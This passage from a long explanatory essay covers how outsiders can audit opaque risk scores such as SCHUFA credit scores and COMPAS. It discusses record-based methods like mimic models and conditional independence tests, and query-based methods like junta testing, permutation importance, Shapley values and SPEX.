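Another man had more than €300,000 available and no debts, but scored only 695 points. His money didn't count because none of the twelve criteria measures savings or income. Someone who has never had a credit card, a loan or a mortgage can still reach 877 points, so being free of debt doesn't explain his low score either. If he has never had any of these, he lost at least 182 points on other criteria, such as recent inquiries or a short time at his address. He could find out which by checking his points for each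 criterion, which the old scores did not allow.

The published points do not help anyone prove that an entry in their file is wrong. One person's dispute was over the age of their address, a criterion worth up to 94 points, and not over the formula. SCHUFA offered to correct the entry only if they supplied an official certificate of residence, which they would have to pay for, and did not explain where its own date came from.

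Other complaints would remain even if all the data and arithmetic were correct. One person asked what their home had to do with their finances. Others objected to losing points for switching to a cheaper bank account, or for never having needed a credit card. A 22-year-old said that the score treated ordinary facts about being young as risks.

vzbv's cases are unrepresentative, but that matters less for complaints about the criteria, because the same points apply to everyone. SCHUFA gives 23 points for a bank contract that is four years old and 69 for one that is at least 20 years old. A 22-year-old who got his first bank contract and credit card at 18 is therefore at least 69 points below the maximum on those two criteria, however reliably he pays. But a handful of cases can't show whether SCHUFA often ignores people's letters. vzbv concludes that the cases reveal structural defects in the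 score's fairness and clarity. The published points support that conclusion on the criteria better than the cases support it on customer service.

SCHUFA defends the criteria on statistical grounds. It says that people who have recently moved are more likely to have trouble paying, and that people with mortgages default less, partly because banks examine them so closely first. According to vzbv, SCHUFA says it is working on a solution for account switching. SCHUFA also advises people to choose financial products they can keep for a long time, and to take out one large loan instead of several small ones. Some people in vzbv's report already felt pushed to arrange their contracts around the score. If many people keep an expensive account just for the points, the age of an account may become a weaker sign of reliability.

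Outsiders can't easily check the statistical defence. Anyone can confirm that 20 years at one address earns 94 points, but testing whether 94 is the right number requires records of who defaulted. Even if the address criterion predicts default, the score could be nearly as accurate without it. SCHUFA dropped the number of credit cards because it was hard to explain, even though this made the score less accurate. It could also refit the score without the address criterion and publish the change in AUC.

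## What can past scores alone reveal about a score's inputs?

Most risk scores have no published table of inputs like the one for SCHUFA's new score, and outsiders usually can't submit test cases either. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) found in *Access Denied* that auditors of public-sector algorithms most often see only a sample of inputs and outputs. ProPublica obtained its COMPAS records through a public records request, and researchers studying a risk score used by American immigration enforcement needed court orders to get theirs.

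An auditor can tell from records that a score treats groups differently without knowing its inputs. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined an algorithm used to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The institute had only counts of the algorithm's right and wrong decisions for each gender, but these served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. Much of the recent research on limited access also concerns gaps between groups. For example, *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) compares groups' average scores or log-odds if the auditor can see them, and their yes-or-no decisions otherwise.

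An auditor needs many records even to measure a gap between groups. In a simulation by Zaccour and colleagues, a model flagged Black and white parolees at rates 7 percentage points apart, but in more than a tenth of the samples of 1,000 people, the gap appeared in the wrong direction. Finding out which inputs produced the scores is harder, because the auditor must separate the effects of overlapping inputs.

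### Looking for matching pairs

The simplest method is to look for two past applicants who differ in only one field and have different scores. This is the same test as querying the scoring system with two made-up applicants, except that the auditor has to find the pair in past records, and those records must contain everything the system received.

Such pairs quickly become rare as the number of fields grows. Take 100,000 records made up of unrelated yes-or-no fields, each "yes" half the time. With *n* records and *d* other fields, the expected number of pairs that match on all the others and differ on the field in question is

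$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\times\frac{1}{2^{\,d+1}}$$

| Other fields | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected useful pairs | 2.4 million | 2,400 | 2 | 0.002 |

Real records contain more matches than this, because their fields contain overlapping information and many are "no" for nearly everybody. But a single field such as income, recorded to the cent, can eliminate almost all of those matches. The auditor then has to learn from people who are only similar, which requires a model of how the score varies between them.

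### Copying the score with an additive model

*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) uses two additive models to investigate a risk score's inputs. The auditor needs the score, recorded fields and real outcome for each past case.

1. **Put scores and outcomes on the same scale.** The Chicago police score, for example, hardly tracked risk below 350 points and then tracked it steeply. The auditor stretches such a score until it rises in a straight line with the log-odds of the outcome.
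2. **Fit an additive model to the scores.** This "mimic" model learns to predict the score that each person received. The auditor includes every recorded field, even race or sex, whether or not the vendor says that the score uses it.
3. **Fit a second additive model to the outcomes.** It has the same form and uses the same people and fields, but it predicts who actually defaulted or reoffended.
4. **Subtract the curves.** For each field, the auditor takes the mimic's curve minus the outcome model's curve and puts error margins around the difference.

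A flat curve in the mimic suggests that the score does not use the field. If the outcome model's curve for that field slopes, the field contains useful information that the score leaves out. If both curves slope but differ, the score may give the field more or less weight than it should have for predicting outcomes.

Tan and colleagues checked the method on a rule with a known formula, which estimates whether a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon. The rule gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. They scored 126,457 stops with it and gave the mimic 40 features. The mimic recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave the other 37 features zero weight. This was an easy test, since the rule is itself a sum and the records contained all three of its inputs.

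Chicago provided a more realistic test. The city's police scored people's chance of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. They released 16 features and said that the score used eight. The mimic model, trained to predict the score, had curves with clear slopes for those eight and flat curves for the other eight, which included race and sex. The outcome model, trained on what actually happened, found some signal in the unused features, so the flat curves were not simply due to a lack of information in the data.

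The Chicago result is impressive, although it was checked against the police's own statement. The mimic's typical error was 17.2 points on a 500-point scale, compared with 14.0 for a random forest, so the real formula probably combines features in ways that a separate curve for each feature can't represent. A feature can also have a flat curve and still affect the score. If being young adds a point for half the applicants and removes one for the other half, the effects cancel out on average.

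### Testing for missing inputs

The mimic can learn only from the fields in the records. To find out whether important fields are missing, Tan and colleagues check whether the mimic and the outcome model make errors on the same people.

A lender might also count gaps in employment, which the auditor's records leave out. People with gaps would then get higher scores than the mimic model predicts. If they also default more often, the outcome model would underestimate their risk too, so the two models' errors would be correlated.

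For COMPAS, the 95 percent interval for this correlation was 0.10 to 0.13. For the other three scores (Chicago, the New York rule and Lending Club), no interval went above 0.03. The New York result means little because the mimic made almost no errors there.

Nobody can predict exactly who will reoffend, so the outcome model's errors are mostly chance, and even a correlation of 0.1 with the mimic's errors can be meaningful. Suppose a missing fact explained all of the mimic's errors and moved each person's chance of rearrest from 50 percent to either 45 or 55 percent. The correlation between the two models' errors, counting overestimates and underestimates with opposite signs, would still be only 0.1.

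The COMPAS mimic's poor fit also suggests that it lacked some of the score's inputs. Its typical error was about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10, while predicting the average for everyone would give an error of 2.9 if scores were spread evenly. A random forest did no better than the additive model, so the additive form was probably not the problem. A lack of data was not the main problem either, because training on 3,000 more people reduced the error only from 2.00 to 1.98.

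The test detects only missing inputs that also predict the outcome. Suppose the lender adds a point for applying by phone, and phone applicants default no more often than others. Leaving out that input will cause errors in the mimic but not in the outcome model, so the two models' errors will be unrelated and the test will miss it. This is a serious gap because auditors would especially want to catch an input that raises people's scores without helping to predict the outcome.

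### Fitting COMPAS with half its inputs missing

Researchers have fitted models to COMPAS scores, with conflicting results. Tan and colleagues' model of the scores gave 18- and 19-year-olds a low risk, although their model of actual outcomes gave that group the highest risk. Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, found that the average violence score was highest at 18 and fell steeply until about 30. The two studies used different versions of the score, and only 3 percent of the people in Tan and colleagues' data were between 18 and 20. But an auditor who read only one of the studies could misjudge how COMPAS treats teenagers.

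Stevenson and Slobogin studied 4,020 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Age alone explained 57 percent of the variation in their violence scores, and age and prior arrests together explained 68 percent. All seven factors studied, including race, gender and the current charge, explained 72 percent. The criminal history factors without age explained only about 20 percent.

These figures show that young people get much higher scores, but not how much of the difference comes from age itself. The COMPAS questionnaire also covers work and education, which the records lack. If young defendants are more often out of work, and COMPAS adds points for unemployment, those points will appear as an effect of age in a model with no employment field. Rudin and colleagues consider both studies invalid for this reason.

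Stevenson and Slobogin acknowledge the problem, but reply that it makes little practical difference whether age affects the score directly or through something like employment. That seems right for their purpose, which was to warn judges that a "high risk" label may mostly reflect youth, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to establish whether the score uses age as an input. Rudin and colleagues also object that Stevenson and Slobogin used only linear models. This seems mistaken about age, because Stevenson and Slobogin gave each year of age its own term, which can fit a curve of any shape.

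### Reconstructing COMPAS from its lowest scores

Rudin and colleagues tried to get around the missing inputs by starting from the formula in the vendor's guide for practitioners. With *w* for the secret weights, and *V*, *E* and *N* for the subscales on violence, work and education, and noncompliance, it is

$$\text{violence score} = -w_1(\text{age}) - w_2(\text{age at first arrest}) + w_3V + w_4E + w_5N$$

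The records had 11 of the 26 questionnaire items behind the three subscales, and none of the 12 items on work and education.

The argument uses only the lowest score at each age. In the formula, only current age and age at first arrest can lower the score. The lowest-scoring 30-year-old should therefore have the least risky answers on all three subscales and a first arrest at 30, the latest age possible. For that person, the subscales contribute nothing and the two ages are equal, so the score is −(*w*₁ + *w*₂) × age. If the guide is right, the lowest scores plotted against age should lie on a straight line.

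They do not. Rudin and colleagues fitted a line with several bends to 92 people who seemed to meet these conditions:

| Age | Change in the lowest violence score per year of age |
|---|---|
| Up to 21.8 | −0.205 |
| 21.8 to 34.5 | −0.070 |
| 34.5 to 47.9 | −0.040 |
| Over 47.9 | −0.026 |

An extra year of age lowers the score about eight times as much at 20 as at 50. The lowest scores on the general COMPAS scale, which covers all offences, also fall more slowly at older ages, though the slowdown is smaller.

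An advantage of the method is that unrecorded inputs can only push people above the lowest score at their age. As long as at least one person at each age has none of these extra points, it doesn't matter how many everyone else has or whether the points are related to age.

Rudin and colleagues could not check whether the data include someone with the least risky work and education answers at each age, because they had no data on those items. They argue that such answers are probably common, since each item has only a few possible values. This is plausible for 30-year-olds but less so for 18-year-olds, many of whom have not finished school or held a steady job. If work and education added points to the score of every 18-year-old in the data, the lowest score at that age would be too high, and the curve would look too steep. This could explain part of the bend at 22, but it is a less natural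 explanation for the bends at 35 and 48.

The lowest scores also don't reveal the separate effects of current age and age at first arrest. Everyone used to fit the curve was first arrested at their current age, so the curve shows the two effects combined. Because the curve bends, at least one of the effects must be nonlinear, but these people's records can't show which.

### The vendor's reply and ProPublica's regression

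Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, who work for the vendor, replied in 2020 that the guide was not a technical document and that "appropriate variable transformations" were beyond its scope. Rudin and colleagues took this as a sign that the real formula is nonlinear in age. The reply does not confirm this, but together with the Florida scores it makes the published linear formula hard to believe.

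One of Jackson and Mendoza's two more specific objections concerned a test in which Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve from the scores and tried to predict what was left, both with and without age. Including age barely improved the predictions, which Rudin and colleagues took as evidence that the curve had captured its whole effect. Jackson and Mendoza pointed out that both versions included age at first arrest, which could have stood in for age. Rudin and colleagues answered that they had looked for an effect of age at first arrest and found none.

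The other objection was that COMPAS counts arrests, while Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When they counted arrests instead, the relationship between the general score and criminal history became somewhat clearer. Their original conclusion that COMPAS depends only weakly on criminal history is therefore shaky. An auditor with the right raw records can still miss an input the score uses by computing the feature differently from the vendor.

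The age curve also affects the best-known claim about COMPAS. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reported that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get higher general scores, and 77 percent more likely to get higher violence scores. These figures came from regressions that controlled for age, gender, earlier crimes and later reoffending.

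According to Rudin and colleagues, ProPublica controlled for age by sorting defendants into three broad bands. On their curve, the lowest violence score falls by 0.71 between ages 19 and 24, which is a large drop given that the standard deviation of all violence scores in Stevenson and Slobogin's data is 0.86. A regression that puts 19- and 24-year-olds in the same band treats them as the same age, so if the Black defendants in that band are younger on average than the white ones, it will attribute part of the effect of age to race.

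After Rudin and colleagues subtracted their own age curve from the COMPAS violence score, adding race hardly helped to predict the remainder. With boosted trees, the typical error fell only from 0.452 to 0.443. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race beyond age and criminal history. This considerably weakens the evidence from ProPublica's regression, but it does not prove that race has no effect, because Rudin and colleagues' models also left much of the score unexplained. Nor does it change the regression's finding that Black defendants got higher scores on average.

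Some cases in the records deserve a closer look. One person with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including attempted armed robbery and battery on police officers, had the lowest possible violence score. Someone may have entered the criminal history wrongly, or the formula may differ from the published one in other ways. Rudin and colleagues could not determine which.

### Fields that move together

The two ages in COMPAS illustrate a more general limit. Suppose everyone in a lender's records with an account under two years old is also under 25, and everyone with an older account is 25 or over. One formula gives a point for a new account and another gives a point for being under 25. Both produce the same score for every person in the file, so no analysis of those records can determine which one the lender uses, however many more records with the same pattern are added.

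If the two fields agree for 99 percent of 10,000 applicants, all the evidence about which field the score uses comes from the other 100. Those 100 may be unusual in other ways. For example, a 40-year-old with a new account may have just moved from abroad, and the score may depend on something about the move that isn't in the records.

Even when no two fields move together perfectly, an auditor can't prove from records whether a score uses a particular field without assuming something about the formula. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the score still depends on age when all the other fields are held fixed. Statisticians call the absence of such a link conditional independence. Shah and Peters (2020) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that this is hard to test when the other fields vary continuously, as income does.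 If a test raises false alarms at most 5 percent of the time whatever the data look like, it also has at most a 5 percent chance of detecting a real link, which is no better than ignoring the records and raising an alarm at random one time in twenty.

An auditor can test whether age and the score are related at all by shuffling the ages among the applicants many times and checking whether the real data show a stronger link than the shuffled data. To test for a link with income held fixed, the auditor would have to shuffle ages only among people with the same income. If no two applicants have exactly the same income, each group contains one person and there is nothing to shuffle. Some formula based on income alone, however jagged, would then reproduce every score in the file.

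The problem disappears if the other fields take only a few values. Shah and Peters note that with one yes-or-no field, the auditor can run the test separately in each of the two groups and combine the results. But each additional yes-or-no field doubles the number of groups, so with many fields most groups will contain one person or nobody. The same problem therefore returns as features are added, even if none of them is continuous.

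Shah and Peters conclude that an auditor needs some knowledge of the subject to choose a suitable test. In the test they propose, the auditor predicts age from the other fields, predicts the score from the same fields, and checks whether the two sets of errors are correlated. If people who are older than predicted also have lower scores than predicted, the score probably depends on age.

This works only if the product of the two predictions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/*n* as the number of records *n* grows. That tends to be harder with many features, because there is more to learn from the same records. Like the mimic's curves, the test can also miss an effect that raises some people's scores and lowers others'.

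The theorem describes the worst case, and few real scores are as jagged as the ones in that case. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* argues that the theorem doesn't seem to explain why popular tests fail so often on real problems. An auditor who can justify assuming a smooth or simple formula can therefore learn something from records, but can't count on a standard test to be right.

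A cautious auditor can examine all the models that copy the scores about equally well, instead of only the best one. Rudin and colleagues mention an analysis in which Fisher, Rudin and Dominici took all the models that closely approximate COMPAS and found which depend most and least on race. If even the model that depends least on a field depends on it substantially, the auditor has fairly good evidence that the score uses either that field or something correlated with it that is missing from the records. If some equally good model does not use the field, the auditor cannot tell from the records whether the score does.

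## What can an auditor find out by querying the score?

Suppose again that everyone in a lender's records with an account under two years old is also under 25. An auditor cannot tell from those records whether the score adds a point for the new account or for the applicant's youth. An auditor who can submit made-up applicants can often find out by scoring a 40-year-old with a new account and the same 40-year-old with an old one. If the two scores differ, the score uses account age. Two more queries, which change the applicant's age but not the account's, test whether the score uses the applicant's age.

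### Changing one field at a time

If a record has 500 fields, the auditor can submit one starting record and 500 copies, each with a different field changed. If a copy's score differs from the starting record's, that shows the score uses the changed field. The other fields remain in doubt, mainly because some rules have more than one condition, so changing one field may not change the score.

If the lender adds a point only for a missed payment on a new account, changing either field alone does not change the score of a starting record that has neither. The auditor therefore has to try different starting records, and the number needed depends on how many conditions a rule can have.

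Bshouty and Costa (2017) study this problem for yes-or-no fields in *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries*. In the worst case, an auditor needs at least 2ᵈ queries to find a rule that applies only when *d* fields have particular values. A score with the rule and a score without it give identical answers unless the auditor submits a record with those values.

Random records come close to this minimum. If each of the 500 fields is "yes" half the time, 57 random records have at least a 95 percent chance of containing all four combinations of values for every pair of fields. Covering every combination of values for every five fields takes about 1,030 records. For every ten fields it takes about 58,000, so the method needs a very large number of records if rules can have many conditions.

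### Group testing

An auditor can save queries by changing many fields at once and then splitting the group that affects the score. Suppose record A scores 0 and record B, which differs from it in all 500 fields, scores 3. The auditor makes a hybrid with the first 250 fields from B and the rest from A. If the hybrid scores 0, at least one of the last 250 fields affects the score, because copying them from B as well would raise it to 3. If the hybrid scores anything else, at least one of the first 250 fields affects the score.

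Nine such halvings narrow the 500 fields down to one. The auditor then has two records that differ only in that field but have different scores, which proves that the score uses the field, just as a single-field test would. Blais (2009) builds on this search in *Testing Juntas Nearly Optimally* and credits the idea to Blum, Hellerstein and Littlestone.

To find the next used field, the auditor gives B the same value as A in the field just found and compares the two records again. If the score uses five fields, finding them takes 52 queries: two for the original records, nine for each search, and one after each search to see whether the scores still differ. Testing the fields one at a time would take 501 queries.

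This count assumes that effects do not cancel. In the toy loan score, an applicant with a new account and two recent applications has 1 point, and so does an applicant with an old account and four recent applications. An auditor who swapped both fields together would see no change and might wrongly conclude that the score uses neither. Cancellation is a real risk with small whole-number points but should be much rarer with scores that have many decimals. Comparing several random pairs of records reduces the risk further.

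The auditor can also combine group testing with the random records from the previous method. The auditor submits all 1,030 records and looks for two that agree on every used field found so far but have different scores. Repeatedly halving the set of fields on which those two differ finds another used field. When no such pair is left, after about 1,080 queries in total, the list is complete with at least 95 percent confidence. This result holds even with cancellation or rules with several conditions, as long as the score uses no more than five fields.

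### Testing whether a score uses at most *k* inputs

The auditor usually has only the lender's word for that limit. Checking it is a well-studied problem in computer science called junta testing, where a *k*-junta is a function that depends on at most *k* of its inputs. Blais's test works as follows:

1. Draw two random records, and copy the second record's values into the first for every field not yet found to matter.
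2. If the score changes, use the halving search to find a field that matters, and add it to the list.
3. Repeat for 12(*k* + 1)/ε rounds. Reject the claim as soon as the list has more than *k* fields, and otherwise accept it.

Here ε is the share of records on which the auditor is willing to be wrong. For a limit of *k* = 5 inputs and an ε of 1 percent, the auditor needs at most 7,200 rounds of two queries each and six searches of nine queries each, or 14,454 queries in all. With five million fields instead of 500, each search would take 23 queries, which adds only 84 to the total. Blais removes this growth by dividing the fields at random into blocks and searching for blocks instead of single fields. The number of blocks depends only on *k* and ε, so the number of queries does not depend on the total number of fields. It is at most of the order of *k*/ε + *k* log *k*.

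The test always accepts a score that uses at most *k* inputs. If a score differs from every *k*-input score on at least a share ε of records, the test rejects it with a probability of at least two-thirds. Running the test three times and rejecting the score if any run rejects it raises that probability above 96 percent. There is no guarantee for a score that uses more than *k* inputs but agrees with some *k*-input score on all but, say, half a percent of records, so the test may accept it even if those exceptions are exactly the cases where the score uses the date of birth.

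A rejection is much stronger evidence than an acceptance, because it comes with at least *k* + 1 pairs of records, each showing that the score uses a different input. The lender can check this by rerunning the pairs.

A related result in Blais's paper lets an auditor check a specific list of inputs with fewer queries. Suppose a lender says its score uses only 12 of 500 fields. If the score differs from every 12-input score on at least 1 percent of records, then keeping those 12 fields fixed and randomly changing the other 488 changes the score at least 1 percent of the time. Trying this on 299 random records gives a 95 percent chance of seeing the score change at least once.

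Blais's result assumes that each field varies independently in the random records, but real applicants' fields are often related, so 1 percent of random records may correspond to a much larger share of applicants, or to none. *Almost Optimal Distribution-free Junta Testing* (2019) removes the assumption with a test that draws sample records from any population and measures ε on that population. It needs only about *k*/ε queries, apart from logarithmic factors, but it can occasionally reject a valid claim, which Blais's test never does. Zhang's *Near-Linear Regimes for One-Sided Distribution-Free Junta Testing* (2019) gives a test that never rejects a valid claim, whatever the population, but needs roughly *k*² + *k*/ε queries. These tests are for yes-or-no outputs, such as whether a lender approves a loan. *Testing Sparse Functions over the Reals* (2026) gives a test for numerical functions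 that needs about *k* log *k*/ε queries.

An auditor who can query the score needs far fewer scores than one who has only past scores. Beretta, Harms and Koch (2025) prove in *Testing Juntas Optimally with Samples* that the number of random records an auditor needs without queries roughly doubles with every two inputs added to the limit *k*, and also grows slowly with the total number of fields. With queries, the best tests need only about *k* log *k* queries for a fixed ε.

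Real scores might not fit this all-or-nothing question, though. A score may depend on 12 inputs for nearly everybody, with a few harmless exceptions, perhaps for records with missing data. An auditor may want a test that reliably accepts such a score and still rejects worse ones. According to Beretta and colleagues, this "tolerant" testing is known to take many more queries, and the number grows roughly exponentially with the square root of *k* when the auditor has to choose all the queries in advance.

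### How many queries does rare use take?

If a field affects the score for a share *p* of records, the chance that a random sample of *n* records includes none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An auditor needs a sample of about 3/*p* records to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

| How often the field matters | Random records needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
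| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

To detect a field that matters for 1 record in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 queries, each submitting a past record with that field changed. If the auditor doesn't already have the original scores, the number doubles. Even if none of the 30,000 scores changes, the auditor can only conclude that the field probably matters for fewer than 1 record in 10,000. A lender that scores a million people a year could still be using it for almost 100 of them.

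The auditor can find a rule that affects few people with far fewer queries by making rare conditions more common in the test records than in the population. Suppose age affects the score only for applicants with a missed payment, a new account and more than three recent applications, and that each of these independently holds for 5 percent of applicants. Only 1 real applicant in 8,000 meets all three conditions, so finding the rule takes about 24,000 real records. If the auditor makes up records in which each condition independently holds half the time, 1 in 8 meets all three, and 23 records are enough. The made-up records do not show how many real people the rule affects, but once the auditor has found the rule, they can count those people in past records.

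Scores that rarely flag anyone need a different measure of error. Suppose a fraud score flags 1 claim in 1,000. A rule that never flags anyone uses no inputs and agrees with this score on 99.9 percent of claims, so an ordinary junta test with an ε of 1 percent could accept the score as one that uses no inputs. *Testing Juntas and Junta Subclasses with Relative Error* (2025) instead measures error relative to the number of flagged cases and gives an efficient test for this measure.

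### Permutation importance

Many audits and vendor reports rank inputs by importance instead of testing whether the score uses them. To compute permutation importance for account age, an analyst takes past cases with known outcomes, shuffles the account ages among the applicants, rescores everyone and measures how much accuracy falls. If the AUC drops from 0.80 to 0.74, account age has an importance of 0.06.

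Permutation importance measures how much a score's accuracy depends on a field, so it can be close to zero even when the score uses the field. Suppose a lender adds a point for applying by phone, although phone applicants default no more often than similar people who apply online. Shuffling that field moves the point from some applicants to others but leaves the accuracy about the same. The auditor can detect this use by counting how many scores change after the shuffle instead of measuring accuracy. Any change proves that the score uses the field, provided everything else stays fixed.

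Leaving a field out and refitting the model tests whether the developer could have done without it. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) compares such measures and sets out what it means for a feature to be irrelevant under each. In one of its simulations, the formula used both features in several nearly identical pairs. Leaving out one feature hardly affected accuracy, because the other in its pair contained almost the same information, while permutation importance flagged both. A lender could therefore truthfully report that removing the date of birth does not reduce accuracy, even though its current score uses it.

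### Shapley values

Shapley values divide one person's score among its inputs. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among the players, and SHAP is the best-known software for computing them. The calculation starts from the average score and reveals the person's inputs one at a time, crediting each with the resulting change in the expected score. Because that change can depend on which inputs have already been revealed, the calculation averages it over every possible order.

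The expected score depends on how the analyst fills in the fields that are still hidden. The *conditional* version uses values typical of people who share the revealed values, while the *interventional* version uses values from the whole population.

The difference matters a great deal for an audit. Suppose a score equals *x*₁, the number of late payments, and ignores *x*₂, which measures how new the account is. Both are standardised, so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation *r* is 0.6. If the relationship between them is linear, the expected value of *x*₁ for someone with a known *x*₂ is *r*·*x*₂. For an applicant with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 2, the expected scores are:

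| Fields revealed | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Late payments only | 1 | 1 |
| Newness of account only | 1.2 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the conditional version, revealing the newness of the account first adds 1.2, and revealing it second adds nothing. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.6, which leaves only 0.4 for late payments. The field that the score ignores gets most of the credit. In general, the conditional value of the unused field is

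$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(r x_2 - 0) + (x_1 - x_1)\big] = \frac{r x_2}{2}$$

and its interventional value is always zero.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) make the same point in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* with two yes-or-no fields that always match, where the unused field gets exactly half the credit. They argue that the interventional version is right because a program's inputs cause its output, regardless of the causal relationships in the outside world. This argument is convincing for an auditor who wants to know which inputs a score uses. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) is less decisive. It notes that some researchers want a measure that picks up indirect influence, and that both versions have serious practical problems, because the conditional one requires a model of how all the fields are related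 and the interventional one evaluates the score on unrealistic records.

An auditor can't tell from the label "SHAP" which version of Shapley values a report contains. According to Janzing and colleagues, the paper that introduced SHAP proposed conditional values, but its software approximated them with interventional ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that anyone who presents Shapley values name the version, and it seems an auditor should ask for at least that.

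An exactly computed interventional value other than zero proves that the score uses the field, but a value of zero doesn't prove that the score ignores it. In an additive model, an applicant's account age gets a value of zero if it contributes exactly the average amount, even though a different account age would change the score. In models with interactions, a field can also raise the expected score in some orders and lower it in others, so that the changes average to zero.

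### What Shapley values miss about one applicant

People who receive an explanation often have a more specific question, such as whether a slightly higher income would have helped. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that Shapley values can be useless for answering it.

Suppose a score depends only on income. The predicted risk is 30 percent for every income near the applicant's, and 20 percent on average over all applicants. The Shapley value of income is the difference, 10 percentage points. A small rise in income would not change the predicted risk, although the Shapley value makes it look as though the risk would fall. Another applicant could have a predicted risk of exactly 20 percent, at an income where the risk falls steeply as income rises. Income would then have a Shapley value of zero, even though a small rise would lower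 the risk a lot.

The theorem covers any method with two properties. The values must add up to the difference between the person's score and the average score, and in an additive model each field's value must depend only on that field's own curve. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks. If someone uses such values to judge whether a model responds to small changes in a field, they have some chance of correctly detecting a response and some chance of correctly detecting the absence of one. When each chance is taken in the worst case over the possible models, the two add up to at most 100 percent, which random guessing also achieves.

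This holds if the field varies continuously, the averages include people outside the applicant's neighbourhood, and the model could be any member of a rich family, such as neural networks of reasonable size. It doesn't hold for linear models, where a field has the same effect everywhere.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst-case theorem may not describe ordinary models. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval, and tested how well explanation methods could be used to predict whether a small change in a field would matter and in which direction it should go. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. On the five tabular datasets, simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour on inputs close to the person's sometimes did much better.

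These results concern small changes around one record, so a nonzero interventional value still proves that a score uses a field somewhere. But a lender that gives rejected applicants a list of Shapley values should not imply that improving the top item will help. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest changing the input and running the model again instead. In their example, if there is a limit on how abruptly the model's output can change, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to tell, more than 90 percent of the time, whether it responds to small changes in ten features. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

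*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds a similar impossibility for much simpler functions that have only one group of correlated features. It solves this by giving one value to the whole group. This would show an auditor that some count of late payments matters, but not which one.

### Finding combinations among hundreds of inputs

Listing every combination of inputs soon becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. With 100 inputs, there are about 79 million combinations even if each contains no more than five. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) report in *SPEX* that earlier methods for measuring interactions could handle only about 20 inputs, while theirs handles about 1,000.

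SPEX explains one case at a time and was tested mostly on language models, where the inputs are words or sentences. It hides different sets of words and records how the output changes. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", for example, it finds that "never" and "fails" work together as a double negative. It chooses the sets with an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering a message from a noisy signal. The method works only if a few combinations account for most of the output.

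For 100 inputs, SPEX needs about 20,000 queries. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this roughly tenfold in *ProxySPEX* by fitting boosted trees to the model's outputs and extracting the combinations from the trees. They rely on a second regularity, that important large combinations usually contain important smaller ones. In their tests on movie reviews and image captions, this held for more than 80 percent of the smaller combinations they checked.

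If a score adds a point for a missed payment on a new account, each field has an effect on average when the auditor varies both at random, which helps identify the pair. If the score instead adds a point when exactly one of the two is present, ProxySPEX could more easily miss the rule, because neither field has any effect on average.

It is also easy to mistake one effect for another when there are few queries. Suppose an auditor tests three yes-or-no fields with only four records:

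| Missed payment | New account | Applied by phone |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no |
| no | yes | no |
| no | no | yes |

The applicant applied by phone exactly when the first two answers match. If the score rises in the first and last records, the auditor can't tell whether the score uses the phone field or the combination of the first two answers. *CUBE* (2025) arranges the queries to limit this kind of contamination when estimating the effects of single fields and pairs.

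Credit scores may have fewer important combinations than language models. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026) searched two credit datasets for pairs of features that improved an additive model, and kept two pairs on one dataset and five on the other. The unreadable model was no more accurate than the additive one on either dataset. However, the selected pairs varied greatly between splits of the data, and only one pair, the latest repayment status and a bill amount, appeared in all five splits of its dataset. These results suggest that a credit model can often do without combinations, though a particular lender's score may still contain them.

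### Unrealistic cases and limited access

Changing one field while holding the rest fixed can produce an applicant who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old who opened an account 20 years ago. The scoring system may reject the record or return a score it would never give a real person. An input that matters only for such records has no effect on real applicants. The auditor can avoid these records by using only values found among similar applicants, but this makes it harder to separate the effects of fields that vary together. If all young applicants have new accounts, for example, the auditor can't test age separately from account age without creating an unusual record.

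As a sensible compromise, an auditor can test unusual records but exclude impossible ones. Last year's file may not include a 40-year-old with a first account, but such a person could apply next year, perhaps after moving from abroad, whereas no 19-year-old will apply with a 20-year-old account. Hiding a field, as SPEX does with words, raises the same difficulty. A credit file has no neutral value for income, so the auditor has to substitute another income, and the result can depend on which one.

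Access can be limited in other ways. If the lender fetches the credit file itself, the auditor can change only the answers on the application form. If the lender wants all the test cases in one batch, the auditor cannot use the halving search, because each query in it depends on the previous answer. Beretta and colleagues cite a proof that, for correlated records, any junta test with queries chosen in advance needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with *k*.

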